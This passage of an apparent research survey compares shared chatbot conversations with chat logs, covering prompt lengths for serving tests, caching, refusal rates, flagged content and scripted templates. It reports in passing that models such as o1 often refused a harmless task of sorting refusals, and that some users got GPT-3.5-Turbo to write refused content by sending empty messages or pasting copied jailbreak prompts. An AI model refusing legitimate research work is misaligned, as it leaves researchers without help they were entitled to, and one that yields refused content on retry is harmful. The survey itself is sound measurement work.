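| Azure conversations, 2024 | 928 | Not given | 41 | Not given |
| Kimi | 6,345 | Not given | 30 | Not given |
| Commercial platform, 2025–26 | Thousands | 5,847 | A few hundred, falling below 100 | 412 |

In *TeDiServe*, the median Azure input is about 33 times as long as the median ShareGPT prompt, but the median Azure reply is less than a fifth as long as the median ShareGPT reply. This matters because inputs and replies strain the hardware differently. The software can process the whole input at once, which takes a lot of computation, but it has to generate the reply one token at a time, which depends more on memory speed. A load with short prompts and long replies, like ShareGPT's, therefore mostly tests reply generation.

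This mismatch has more to do with how engineers use the dataset than with sharing, which should favour long conversations. A chatbot's input at each exchange includes the whole conversation so far, but many test loads use only the opening message. *Asymmetric Virtual Memory Paging for Hybrid Mamba-Transformer Inference* (2026) found a median of 25 tokens for ShareGPT's opening messages, close to *TeDiServe*'s 28. When the vLLM team included the history in a separate chatbot test, most inputs reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. The real records also include documents, automated requests and coding agents, which ShareGPT from early 2023 mostly lacks.

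If engineers do include the history, the bias towards long conversations inflates estimates of input even more than estimates of conversation length. With ShareGPT's averages of 94 tokens per user message and 348 per reply, the input is 94 tokens at the first exchange and about 4,100 at the tenth. In the earlier example, where conversations average 2.5 exchanges in all use and 5.3 among shared chats, the software would process about 2,600 input tokens per conversation in all use and 8,900 per shared conversation. Someone who used the shared chats to plan for ordinary use would expect 3.4 times the actual input, although the shared conversations are only about twice as long.

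The choice of test load can also change the gain measured for a new technique. *Asymmetric Virtual Memory Paging* measured a 13.3-fold gain from a way of allocating memory with artificial prompts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, but only a 2.36-fold gain with ShareGPT's prompt lengths. Agrawal and colleagues cite earlier work in which tuning a system for one load cut its performance on another by up to half. They examined the tests behind twelve serving systems and judged that only three used sufficiently varied loads.

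Conversation length matters especially for *caching*, in which the software keeps its intermediate results for text it has already processed, so that it can reuse them when the user sends another message instead of processing the whole history again. *Cost-Efficient Large Language Model Serving for Multi-turn Conversations with CachedAttention* (2024) reported that caching cut the wait for the first token by up to 87% on ShareGPT. But ShareGPT doesn't record when users replied, so it can't show whether the results would still have been in memory.

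Alibaba's records do include timestamps. Wang and colleagues found that even an unlimited cache could have reused only 62% of the intermediate results in the chatbot traffic and 54% in requests from business customers' programs, compared with more than 80% in earlier tests on synthetic loads. In the business traffic, 97% of the reuse came from requests that opened a conversation, because programs send the same instructions repeatedly. A test load made of ShareGPT conversations would not include that kind of reuse. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) uses ShareGPT as an example of traffic with little to reuse, because its test draws conversations independently.

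Unrealistic arrival times can cause large errors even when the lengths are right. Xiang and colleagues estimated how many copies of a model Alibaba would need to serve 30,000 real requests over ten minutes within set time limits. A simple load that resampled Alibaba's own requests led to an estimate of 12 copies, half the number needed. ServeGen, which imitates individual customers and their bursts of activity, led to an estimate of 25, which was 4% too many. Because the simple load drew on Alibaba's requests, the shortfall does not measure the harm from using ShareGPT's lengths. An engineer who combines ShareGPT with random arrivals risks errors in both lengths and arrival times.

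Engineers can now take lengths and times from real traffic and use ShareGPT only for the text. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that does this, based on 1.48 billion requests to a commercial marketplace. Most replies there had at most 300 tokens, so ShareGPT's reply lengths are not always unrealistic, but very long inputs were more common than in earlier records. Neither shared conversations nor chat logs are a good substitute for coding-agent traffic because, as *TraceLab* (2026) points out, chat datasets lack the long contexts these agents build up and the pauses while they wait for their tools.

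## Comparing refusals and harmful content

When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the user may leave without sharing the conversation, or may post the refusal for others to laugh at. Refusals could therefore be either rarer or more common in shared conversations than in ordinary use. Finding out which would require counting them the same way in both kinds of dataset.

### Counting refusals

The quickest way to find refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". This takes little computing power and works the same way on every dataset, but it misses refusals in other wordings or languages. It can also mistake a story in which a character apologises and says no for a refusal. The main alternative is a *model judge*, a language model that reads the request and the reply and decides whether the chatbot refused.

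Judges often disagree about partial refusals, such as a reply that declines to write an insult but offers a polite complaint instead. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) labelled replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat with two judges, GPT-5.4 mini and WildGuard, an open model for detecting refusals and harmful text. The judges agreed on 89% of first replies. Much of this agreement could be chance, because most replies are not refusals. Two judges that each labelled a random tenth of the replies as refusals would agree on 82%. In one sample of GPT-4o-mini's replies, WildGuard disagreed with 82% of GPT-5.4 mini's refusal labels and classified those replies as answers.

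Judges can also fail on the most harmful conversations. OpenAI's content filter blocked some of Kireyev's requests to GPT-5.4 mini, so only WildGuard labelled the replies in those requests. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) tried to use newer models such as OpenAI's o1 to sort refusals by reason, but the models often refused to do it.

Von Recum and colleagues distinguish two kinds of refusal. In a *should not* refusal, the chatbot declines for reasons such as law, privacy, copyright or sexual content. In a *cannot* refusal, it lacks something it needs, such as an image tool, recent news or code the user forgot to paste. Both can begin with "I can't", so searching for refusal phrases doesn't separate them. WildChat's users had only a chat window, while many of ShareChat's had web search and image tools. ShareChat would therefore probably contain fewer *cannot*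 refusals even if sharing had no effect.

Sorting refusals into finer categories is hard even for people. Four annotators sorted 501 refusals into 16 categories, and all four chose the same category for only 27% of them. The best general-purpose model matched the majority's choice 52% of the time. The team had picked varied and unusual refusals, so a typical sample would probably be easier to classify.

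The same collection has 4,894 refusals from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 884 from an English copy of ShareGPT. Von Recum and colleagues found these by starting with some known refusals, searching for replies with similar embeddings, and keeping those that a model classified as refusals. The counts depend on how that search went, so they can't be used to compare refusal rates, even though dividing them by the sizes of the full datasets gives a figure about twice as high for ShareGPT.

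### Refusal rates in the two logs

Kireyev reports refusal rates for 15 models, based on 354,127 English conversations. The WildChat conversations come from the gated version of WildChat-4.8M, which keeps harmful content. Kireyev treats a prompt as risky if its highest score from OpenAI's moderation service is above 0.01. This threshold is low, and the service does not flag many of the prompts above it. The table shows rates for most of the general samples, and its last column is calculated from Kireyev's counts.

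| Log | Model | Refusals among all replies | Refusals among first replies to risky prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Llama 2 Chat 13B | 21.8% | 68.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Claude Instant 1 | 13.2% | 45.8% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Llama 13B, without chat training | 11.8% | 24.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Koala 13B | 10.1% | 36.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10.1% | 33.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Vicuna 13B | 9.5% | 24.3% |
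| LMSYS-Chat-1M | GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.6% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Vicuna 33B | 6.3% | 7.7% |
| WildChat | GPT-4o-mini | 5.7% | 13.3% |
| WildChat | GPT-4o | 4.2% | 9.3% |
| WildChat | GPT-4.1-mini | 1.9% | 1.8% |

The Llama model without chat training never learned to decline requests, so many of its "refusals" are probably replies that simply fail to answer.

Kireyev also drew larger samples of WildChat that contain only risky prompts. In these, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 4.1% of opening prompts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo refused 8.7%. The rates for risky prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M are about seven times as high for GPT-4 and four times as high for GPT-3.5-Turbo, although neither dataset consists of conversations that users chose to share. The model versions may differ, and the prompts do differ, since some WildChat users pasted jailbreak prompts designed to prevent refusals. A shared corpus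 in which GPT-4 refused 10% of risky prompts would seem to have few refusals compared with LMSYS-Chat-1M but many compared with WildChat.

Refusal rates can differ even between two samples of the same model's conversations in WildChat. GPT-4.1-mini refused 1.8% of risky opening prompts in the general sample but 14.5% in the risky-only sample. The second sample's 20,690 conversations came from only 1,017 IP addresses, so a few heavy users with similar prompts probably explain much of the difference.

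Refusal rates can also change while the model stays the same. One version of GPT-4-Turbo refused 8.4% of risky prompts in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024, presumably because users were asking for different things.

### How a refusal affects the rest of a conversation

Conversations that open with a refusal tend to be short, but the refusal may not be the reason. Many people who send risky prompts would have left after one reply anyway. To isolate the effect of refusal, Kireyev used the fact that a chatbot chooses each token partly by chance, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, ten WildChat conversations opened with an identical request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin to act like a dog. GPT-4-Turbo refused nine times and complied once.

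Identical prompts are too rare to support the whole analysis, so Kireyev also compared prompts with similar embeddings and moderation scores. One statistical model predicts m(x), the chance that a user sends another message after getting an answer to prompt x. Another predicts e(x), the chance that the chatbot refuses x. The estimated effect of a refusal, for the prompts that the chatbot did refuse, is

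(1/R) × [Σ over refused chats (y − m(x)) − Σ over answered chats (y − m(x)) × e(x)/(1 − e(x))],

where R is the number of refused chats, and y is 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if not. The first sum compares what users did after a refusal with what the model predicts they would have done after an answer. The second sum corrects errors in those predictions, with the most weight on answered prompts that the chatbot was likely to refuse.

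In one of the refused cartoon chats, m(x) was 0.293 and the user left, which adds −0.293 to the total inside the brackets. The user also left the answered chat, where m(x) was 0.371 and e(x) was 0.497. The prediction m(x) was too high for this chat, so it adds 0.371 × 0.497/0.503 = 0.367 to the total.

Kireyev applied this to 19 combinations of model and sample, of which 13 had enough data for a precise estimate:

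| Model | Sample | Change in the chance of another user message, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky only | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky only | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky only | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
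| Vicuna 13B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky only | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala 13B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky only | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky only | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama 13B, without chat training | LMSYS-Chat-1M | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
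| GPT-3.5-Turbo | WildChat, risky only | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven of the 13 cases, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six estimates are compatible with no effect. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, Kireyev's figures imply that a refusal cut the chance from about 28% to 14%. A simple comparison of refused and answered chats could be badly misleading. For Koala, it would suggest a drop of 21 points instead of 3.

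The positive estimate for GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to come from persistent users. After a refusal, 41% of their next messages were empty. An empty message made the chatbot try again, and the new reply often contained what it had just refused to write. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points and was indistinguishable from zero.

Users who continued after a refusal mostly kept asking for the same thing. Across the 13 cases, they repeated or rephrased the request in 58% of their non-empty messages and tried pressure or a jailbreak in another 20%. They changed the subject in about 10% and complained in 8%.

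The method works only if the embedding and moderation score capture every feature of a prompt that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. In six of the 13 cases, a hidden factor could overturn the result only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal. The choice of judge matters more for some of the smaller estimates. With WildGuard's labels alone, Vicuna 13B's effect shrinks from −7.1 to −1.8 points and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

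A user who pastes the same prompt into a new chat also counts as having left the old one. The results can so overstate how many people give up after a refusal, though they still show how refusals shorten individual conversations. Kireyev warns against assuming that these effects are the same size in consumer products, because both logs attract enthusiasts and testers.

### Whether people share refusals

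If people prefer to share longer conversations, those that open with a refusal should be somewhat rarer in a shared corpus than in chat logs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chats open with a refusal, users continue 14% of these and 28% of the others past the first exchange, and the continued chats average five exchanges. Chats that open with a refusal then average 1.56 exchanges, and the others average 2.12. If people share chats in proportion to length, those that open with a refusal make up 10% of all chats but only 7.6% of shared ones.

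This effect is small enough that a slight preference for sharing refusals would cancel it. In the example, people would only need to be 1.4 times as willing to share a refusal as an equally long chat that opened with an answer. They could easily be that willing when the refusal is absurd. Some users may also share a refusal because they want an audience for their argument with the chatbot. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, the ratio of users who challenged a reply to those who accepted it was about twice as high when the reply contained a refusal, after adjusting for topic, length and model.

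A preference for long chats has the opposite effect on refusals counted anywhere in a conversation, because long chats have more chances to contain one. A shared corpus could therefore have fewer opening refusals than a log but more conversations with at least one refusal. Kireyev measured only the effect of refusals in the first reply, so the effect of later ones is unknown.

No one appears to have measured the refusal rate over all replies in the same way in both kinds of corpus, so it is unknown whether people share conversations with refusals more or less readily than others. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* comes closest, applying one phrase list to ShareChat and WildChat. It reports 2,159 refusals among 368,644 replies across both, or 0.6%. But this count covers only qualifying pairs, so it misses bare refusals, which make no checkable claim, and refusals that ended the conversation.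 The study's breakdown by platform can include bare refusals, but not those that ended a chat. If users in one corpus give up more easily after a refusal, more of that corpus's refusals will go uncounted.

For the missing measurement, a model judge could label the first replies in all of ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations for about $31, at Kireyev's cost of about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. Finding enough conversations in both corpora with the same model version and similar prompts would be harder. Researchers could avoid the need to match model versions by having one model write new replies to both sets of prompts. That would show whether people share the kinds of prompts that chatbots refuse, but not whether a refusal itself makes them want to share.

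### Flagged content by message

Flagged content has been easier to compare, because two teams ran OpenAI's moderation service on individual messages. Yan and colleagues measured ShareChat, and Zhao and colleagues measured the other three corpora:

| Corpus | Kind | User messages flagged | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Shared | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| ShareChat | Shared | 2.9% | 3.2% |
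| LMSYS-Chat-1M, sample of 1,000 | Log | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| WildChat, first release | Log | 6.05% | 5.18% |

Yan and colleagues take ShareChat's low rates as a sign that people avoid sharing such content. The selection rule implies that people share flagged messages about half as readily as other messages if WildChat is the baseline. The ratio rises to 0.94 if the baseline is LMSYS-Chat-1M, though the sample is small and the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.4. The evidence for reluctance therefore depends on WildChat, whose anonymity may have attracted people who wanted this kind of conversation.

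Most of WildChat's flagged content is sexual. Zhao and colleagues found sexual content at a rate of 5.93% in WildChat and 0.08% in ShareGPT, which makes it more than 70 times as common in WildChat. Violence and harassment are about 13 and 12 times as common. People who write erotica with a chatbot have good reasons to keep the chats private and to choose a service without accounts. Either choice could produce the gap in sexual content, and these figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

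Only about 530 of ShareGPT's roughly 330,000 user messages were flagged, which is so few that someone may have cleaned the data first. If users' choices about what to share were the only reason for the difference from WildChat, ShareGPT's users would have been about one fortieth as likely to share a flagged message as any other message, compared with about half as likely in ShareChat. The copy that Zhao and colleagues measured also has suspiciously few non-English messages, and whoever removed those may have removed harmful content too. Von Recum and colleagues note that people who prepare conversations for training remove material they don't want a model to learn from, including refusals.

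Using the wrong version of WildChat can reverse the conclusion. The open release of WildChat-4.8M leaves out the conversations that a classifier marked as toxic, so a researcher who used it as the baseline would find very little flagged content and could conclude that people are more likely to share harmful conversations than harmless ones.

The full version has the opposite problem, because its later conversations seem riskier than those in the first release. In Kireyev's general samples, 39% of the opening prompts to GPT-4o in 2024 and 82% of those to GPT-4.1-mini in 2025 scored above the low threshold for risk, compared with 10% of those to GPT-4 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each dataset comes with its own moderation scores, so different versions of the classifier may account for some of this gap.

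ShareChat's average also depends on its mix of chatbots. OpenAI's service flagged 1.3% of user messages to Perplexity, 2.8% of those to ChatGPT and 4.0% of those to Grok. It flagged 1.8% of Perplexity's replies, 2.9% of ChatGPT's and 6.3% of Grok's. The ChatGPT figures are the fairest to compare with WildChat, and they are close to the overall averages.

Grok's high rate of flagged replies could come from the model or from its users. On all five platforms, Yan and colleagues found that conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, with rank correlations from 0.45 to 0.66. The ranking of platforms depends on the classifier. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies, the most of any platform, while OpenAI's service flagged 3.1%, a lower rate than Grok's or Gemini's. Claude has the fewest conversations, so its rates are the least certain.

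### Flagged content by conversation

*sharetrawl* reports that 6.15% of its conversations are flagged, while WildChat's similar figure of 6.05% is a share of user messages, so the two are not directly comparable. In ShareChat, OpenAI's service flagged 2.9% of user messages, but 6.8% of conversations had at least one flagged user message, and 9.4% had flagged content from either the user or the chatbot.

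The two figures also cover different kinds of content. Of the 14,998 flagged conversations in *sharetrawl*, 84% are labelled misinformation, 45% deception, 27% defamation and 13% sexual (a conversation can have several labels). OpenAI's moderation categories in the WildChat comparison were harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and did not include misinformation or deception. A conversation full of false medical claims could therefore be flagged as harmful in *sharetrawl* but not in WildChat.

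The *sharetrawl* labels come from two models. A cheap model reads every conversation and selects any that might be harmful. Claude Opus 4.8 then scores each of these from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counts as flagged. The maintainers also gave Claude 2,000 conversations that the cheap model had rejected, and Claude flagged one, so the first step loses very little of what Claude would flag. But no human checked Claude's judgements, and misinformation is hard to judge because it depends on facts outside the conversation.

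The rates vary widely by platform:

| Platform | Conversations scored | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 80,196 | 10.37% |
| Kimi | 989 | 9.20% |
| DeepSeek | 1,100 | 8.73% |
| Claude | 7,847 | 7.31% |
| Qwen | 1,148 | 4.97% |
| ChatGPT | 114,008 | 4.13% |
| Manus | 2,122 | 4.05% |
| Gemini | 18,925 | 3.49% |
| Perplexity | 17,662 | 2.28% |

Grok supplies a third of sharetrawl's conversations but 55% of the flagged ones. If the five chatbots that ShareChat covers had the same shares in sharetrawl as in ShareChat, and each kept its flagged rate, the overall rate would be 4.5% instead of 6.15%. The same labels give almost the same rate, 4.49%, for the 9,717 scored conversations from ShareChat's own copy. The maintainers also attribute the difference mainly to the platform mix. So if sharetrawl's overall rate rises in a later update, the reason could be that the maintainers found more Grok links.

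*sharetrawl* also has labels for individual messages from several classifiers. Of the same 1,985,426 messages, Detoxify flagged 1.69% and Llama Guard 3, an open model from Meta, flagged 4.80%. Part of the difference comes from the thresholds the maintainers chose. They count a message as toxic if its Detoxify score is at least 0.5, whereas the WildChat and ShareChat papers used 0.1, so the Detoxify rates in those papers would be higher than *sharetrawl*'s even for identical messages.

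## Finding unusual content in each kind of data

Shared corpora and chat logs both contain many unusual conversations that can distort comparisons. People share jokes, tests and arguments because they expect others to enjoy them. Logs contain many prompts sent by scripts and by users who repeat one prompt hundreds of times.

### Chats that people post on Reddit

Some of the earliest evidence about posted chats comes from r/ChatGPT, Reddit's forum about the chatbot. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2025), in *Interrogating AI*, gathered 10,866 posts made before a 9 January 2023 update tightened ChatGPT's restrictions. They began with the 200 most-commented posts, but these leaned towards controversy and covered similar topics, so they drew 372 at random instead. A shared corpus could have the same problem if its crawler finds links more easily in popular posts than in obscure ones.

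Of the 372 posts, 124 were not about a particular use of ChatGPT, 47 described a practical use, and 201 (54%) were playful. Playful posts therefore made up 81% of those about using the chatbot. The two researchers sorted them into six categories, and a post could belong to more than one:

| Category | Posts | What the users did |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting | 62 | Asked for ChatGPT's opinions, often about itself |
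| Jesting | 49 | Asked for nonsense, such as a report on a World Cup on the Moon |
| Imitating | 44 | Had it play a person, a character, an animal or an object |
| Challenging | 37 | Looked for mistakes, such as calling 27 a prime number |
| Tricking | 27 | Tried to get around its restrictions |
| Contriving | 11 | Asked it to invent something, such as a new colour |

The 54% figure comes from one forum in ChatGPT's first weeks. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng chose Reddit because people post playful content there, and they replaced sexual and other "not safe for work" posts with the next post in line. They also used the comments and the poster's remarks to judge what the user intended. ShareChat contains only the conversations, so the same categories would be harder to apply there.

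Their count of practical uses is easier to compare. Only 17 of the 248 posts about using ChatGPT, or 7%, involved help with writing. Writing made up a similar share of ShareChat's ChatGPT messages (10.6%) but a much larger share of all ChatGPT use (28.1%).

What people post also changes as a product becomes familiar. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about programming and role-playing games became rarer, although ChatGPT kept gaining users. Dai and colleagues suggest that these uses had become routine and no longer seemed worth posting about. Earlier research had found that people often post on social media about things that are new to them or that stir strong emotion.

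A trend in shared data can therefore be the opposite of the trend in use. Suppose programming grows from 5% to 10% of all chats, while users go from being twice as likely to share a programming chat as any other chat to being half as likely. Programming would then fall from 9.5% of shared chats to 5.3%.

Posts about therapy or attachment to ChatGPT, by contrast, began to rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and they make up about 3.5% of the three years' posts. OpenAI estimated that 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social-emotional issues, so the forum has a larger share of this content, though not overwhelmingly larger. The gap was much larger in the week after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, when at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about the new model (30%) involved emotional engagement. A small group of users evidently cared a great deal about it, which a count of messages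 would not show.

### Questions asked in front of an audience

On X, users can ask Grok a question by mentioning it in a public thread, where other people can see the question immediately. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 of these threads from March to early October 2025, containing 1,098,394 posts and involving 241,386 users. The average thread has 6.01 turns, counting each post as a turn. In WildChat, a turn is an exchange, so its average of 2.54 turns is about 5.1 messages, and the two kinds of conversation differ less in length than their turn counts do.

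Software sorted the threads into 1,112 topics. Political and social disputes, including Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety, dominated the ten largest. Users often asked Grok to settle an argument, for example by choosing the most competent candidate in an election. After reading examples, Migliarini and colleagues also described users who tried to provoke Grok for show. In one thread, a user said they would like to see AI "go on a three-day bender", another asked whether Grok could drink, and Grok offered to analyse cocktail recipes.

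Yan and colleagues value share links because users decide to publish a conversation only after having it. The conversations in @GrokSet were public from the start, so users did not pick out the political ones to share afterwards. Its political slant must therefore come mainly from who uses X and what they want from Grok in public. Grok's share links in ShareChat come from a different setting, but the same users and habits could make them political even if people were no more likely to share political chats than other chats.

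The way the team collected threads probably adds to the slant. They searched for Grok's replies in six-hour blocks, usually taking up to 300 conversations from each, and traced each thread back from the reply. A thread with ten replies from Grok was more likely to turn up than a thread with one, so long disputes are probably overrepresented. About a tenth of the threads are incomplete, and X may have deleted the worst replies before the team collected them. The 0.09% of Grok's replies that the team's classifier flagged is therefore a minimum.

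### Templates and scripts in the logs

*WILDVIS* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that draws conversations as dots on a map, with similar opening messages close together. On these maps, WildChat has an isolated cluster of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has clusters about chemistry.

Hicke and Tomlinson counted such templates in the open version of WildChat-4.8M. They counted an opening as a template if at least 100 conversations shared the same first 500 characters. The Midjourney template opens 145,547 conversations, or 4.55% of the dataset. A more common one, which gives the chatbot a persona for a group chat in the online game Blockman Go, opens 200,698 (6.27%). Others are requests for synthetic training data, Russian texts about films, or a check on whether a text is a job description. The ten most common templates make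 up more than 15% of the conversations, and all templates together make up 39%.

Nine of the top ten occur in intense bursts after September 2024, so the tenth, the Midjourney template, is probably the one that *Flipping the Dialogue* found in 81,196 conversations in the first WildChat release. That is about 17% of the release's 478,498 English conversations. WildChat is known as a corpus of writing, but if Zhao and colleagues' classifier counted the Midjourney requests as writing, removing them would lower writing's share of English conversations from 61.9% to about 54%.

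Conversations that share a template do not always come from a script, because many people may paste the same popular prompt. Hicke and Tomlinson report that removing the templated conversations had no significant effect on the WildChat trends they studied.

LMSYS-Chat-1M has similar repetition. Two of the 20 clusters that Zheng and colleagues found contain many samples of the same template. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) reports that one prompt, which asks the chatbot to write a single dot and wait, appears almost 1,000 times. *FactBench* (2024) reports that some users sent thousands of identical prompts. But Kireyev notes that the release has no user identifiers or timestamps, so researchers can't tell from it whether a thousand copies of a prompt, or the conversations in the chemistry clusters, came from one script or from many people.

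The conversations with Vicuna 33B, a larger version of the site's default model, are equally hard to explain. Flagged user messages appear in 23% of them, compared with 3% of those with Vicuna 13B. Vicuna 33B accounts for 3% of the corpus but about 13% of its flagged conversations. The cause could be a few persistent users, a single script, or a wider belief that this model was easy to persuade.

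### Greetings, empty messages and copied prompts

Some repetition comes from greetings rather than templates. In 3% of the conversations in OpenAI's WildChat sample, the user only greeted the chatbot. Such conversations make it hard to measure whether a chatbot succeeded. When Hicke and Tomlinson each labelled 300 WildChat conversations by whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, they agreed on only 62%. Most of their disagreements were about conversations with no concrete task, such as a user saying "Hi" and the chatbot asking how it could help.

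Some WildChat users sent GPT-3.5-Turbo empty messages after a refusal, and a count of exchanges includes these as if the user had replied. A few people can account for much of this kind of behavior. In Kireyev's sample of these conversations, 76% came from users who appeared more than once. Allowing for this made the standard error 6.55 times as large, so the sample was only as informative as one about 43 times smaller with no repeat users.

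Copied jailbreak prompts are spread across more people. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of ones circulating online. The seven most prominent were used 9,845 times in total, which is just under 1% of conversations if each use was in a separate conversation. The most common was used 3,903 times from 211 IP addresses. The second most common was used 2,337 times, but from 531 addresses, the most for any prompt. At most 1,297 addresses used any of the seven, or 0.6% of all addresses in the release.

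People publish jailbreak conversations too. *sharetrawl* labels 1,173 conversations as jailbreaks, about 0.5% of those it scored. The WildChat figure covers only seven prompts but counts them whether or not the reply was harmful, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### How to find clusters

The same procedure works for both kinds of data, though shared corpora usually lack the user identifiers needed for the third step:

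1. Compute an embedding of the first user message in each conversation, and map or cluster the embeddings.
2. Group near-duplicate messages.
3. Count the conversations, distinct users and dates in each large group.
4. Read a random sample from each group, including the later messages.
5. Report the result with and without the groups that look automated.

Deng and colleagues embedded only the first message of each conversation because whole conversations gave less intuitive clusters. They also made a separate map for each language, since some clusters on a combined map merely reflected language. Their map shows 1,500 conversations per dataset, so a group that makes up 0.1% of a dataset would appear as only one or two dots, and finding rare groups requires a much larger sample.

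The second step depends heavily on how similar two texts must be to count as duplicates. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* used MinHash fingerprints, with the numbers in each arranged in seven bands of three. Two texts match if all three numbers agree in at least one band. If s is the number of short word sequences the texts share, divided by the number found in either, the probability of a match is

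1 − (1 − s³)⁷.

This gives 17% for s = 0.3, 61% for s = 0.5 and 99% for s = 0.8, so texts that are only half alike match more often than not. *FactBench* removed prompts only if their similarity was above 0.9.

Different rules remove very different amounts of data:

| Study | Data | What counts as repetition | Share removed or marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flipping the Dialogue* | WildChat, first release, English | Common seven-word sequences, inspected by hand | 20% |
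| Hicke and Tomlinson | WildChat-4.8M, open version | Same first 500 characters in at least 100 conversations | 39% |
| *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* | WildChat, first release | MinHash match | 47% |
| *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* | LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | Same opening message more than three times, or a common template | 62% |
| *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* | WildChat-4.8M, English, after removing overlap | Repeated seven-word sequences | 76% |

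The fourth rule was meant to remove automated prompts, but it also removes every common greeting, even when a different person typed each one. A less drastic option is to group similar prompts and keep a few from each group. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of chatbots' behaviour, grouped WildChat prompts by their first 100 characters and kept at most five per group. This keeps each kind of request in the data but limits its share.

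Another option is to look for repetition within each user's messages. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) treats a WildChat user as scripted if the same 120-character passage recurs in eight or more messages, or in five or more if its coverage also exceeds 40%. This filter removed 5,777 accounts and left 92,557. It doesn't flag a greeting just because many people typed it, but it could remove a novelist who keeps pasting in the same draft.

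### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a log has 100,000 conversations, and a classifier labels 8,000 of them (8%) as chemistry. In a shared corpus, the figure is 3%. If the log represents ordinary use, the selection rule implies that a chemistry chat is 0.36 times as likely to be shared as any other chat.

The researcher then searches the log for near-duplicates and finds three large groups:

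| Group | Conversations | Users | What a sample shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a compound | 6,500 | 1 | Only the compound's name changes, and the chats start seconds apart |
| A riddle copied from the web | 600 | 550 | The same opening, with different follow-ups |
| Drafts of a short story | 300 | 1 | The user edits the text by hand between chats |

The first group almost certainly came from a single user's script. Without it, chemistry makes up 1,500 of 93,500 conversations, or 1.6%, and people seem to share chemistry chats 1.9 times as readily as other chats. Including the script made it look as if they shared them less readily. The script also lowered every other topic's percentage. For instance, 20,000 coding conversations would be 20% of the total with the script and 21.4% without it.

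The riddle should stay in the data, since 550 people chose to send it. The story should stay too, though a cap on conversations per user would limit its weight. An engineer estimating the load on the service would also keep the script, because the servers have to process it like any other traffic.

For LMSYS-Chat-1M, the user column and the chat start times would be blank. The researcher would have to guess from the text which groups were automated, and should show how much the answer changes if the guess is wrong.

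### Which oddities come from sharing

Templates, greetings and empty messages in a log result from free access, programs that use a chat page as a cheap way to reach a model, and people trying out the service, not from a decision to publish. Few people would share a chat that says only "hello", so a shared corpus should contain less of this material.

The jokes and tests in posted chats are harder to attribute to publishing, because people also joke with chatbots in private. The best evidence that publishing matters comes from r/ChatGPT, where posts about programming became rarer as more people used ChatGPT. @GrokSet suggests another cause, which is that people who know they have an audience may use a chatbot differently from the start.

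No one appears to have asked people directly why they publish chatbot conversations. The nearest evidence is *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (2026), which lists humour, commentary, keeping evidence of a post that may disappear, and moving content between platforms. Chatbot users could also want to keep evidence of an answer, because the same question may get a different one next time. Some people may not have wanted an audience, since the Post notes that many may not have realised their shared chats would stay public.

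The link sources recorded in *sharetrawl* could provide better evidence of why people share chats. Researchers could read a few hundred of the posts, forum threads and code files where the links appeared and classify what people said when they shared the chat. That would test the maintainers' warning that people share what is interesting, funny or outrageous, and show how many links people posted for more ordinary reasons, such as documenting code.

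Copied jailbreak prompts belong partly to both groups. They appear in WildChat because its users typed them into a free, anonymous service, but many of those users could copy them only because someone else had published them.

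## Fine-tuning on each kind of data and comparing performance

Compared with models trained on ShareGPT, models trained on WildChat have scored higher and models trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M slightly lower. These results don't show whether shared conversations make better or worse training data, because the datasets also differed in size, date and, probably most importantly, the model that wrote the responses.

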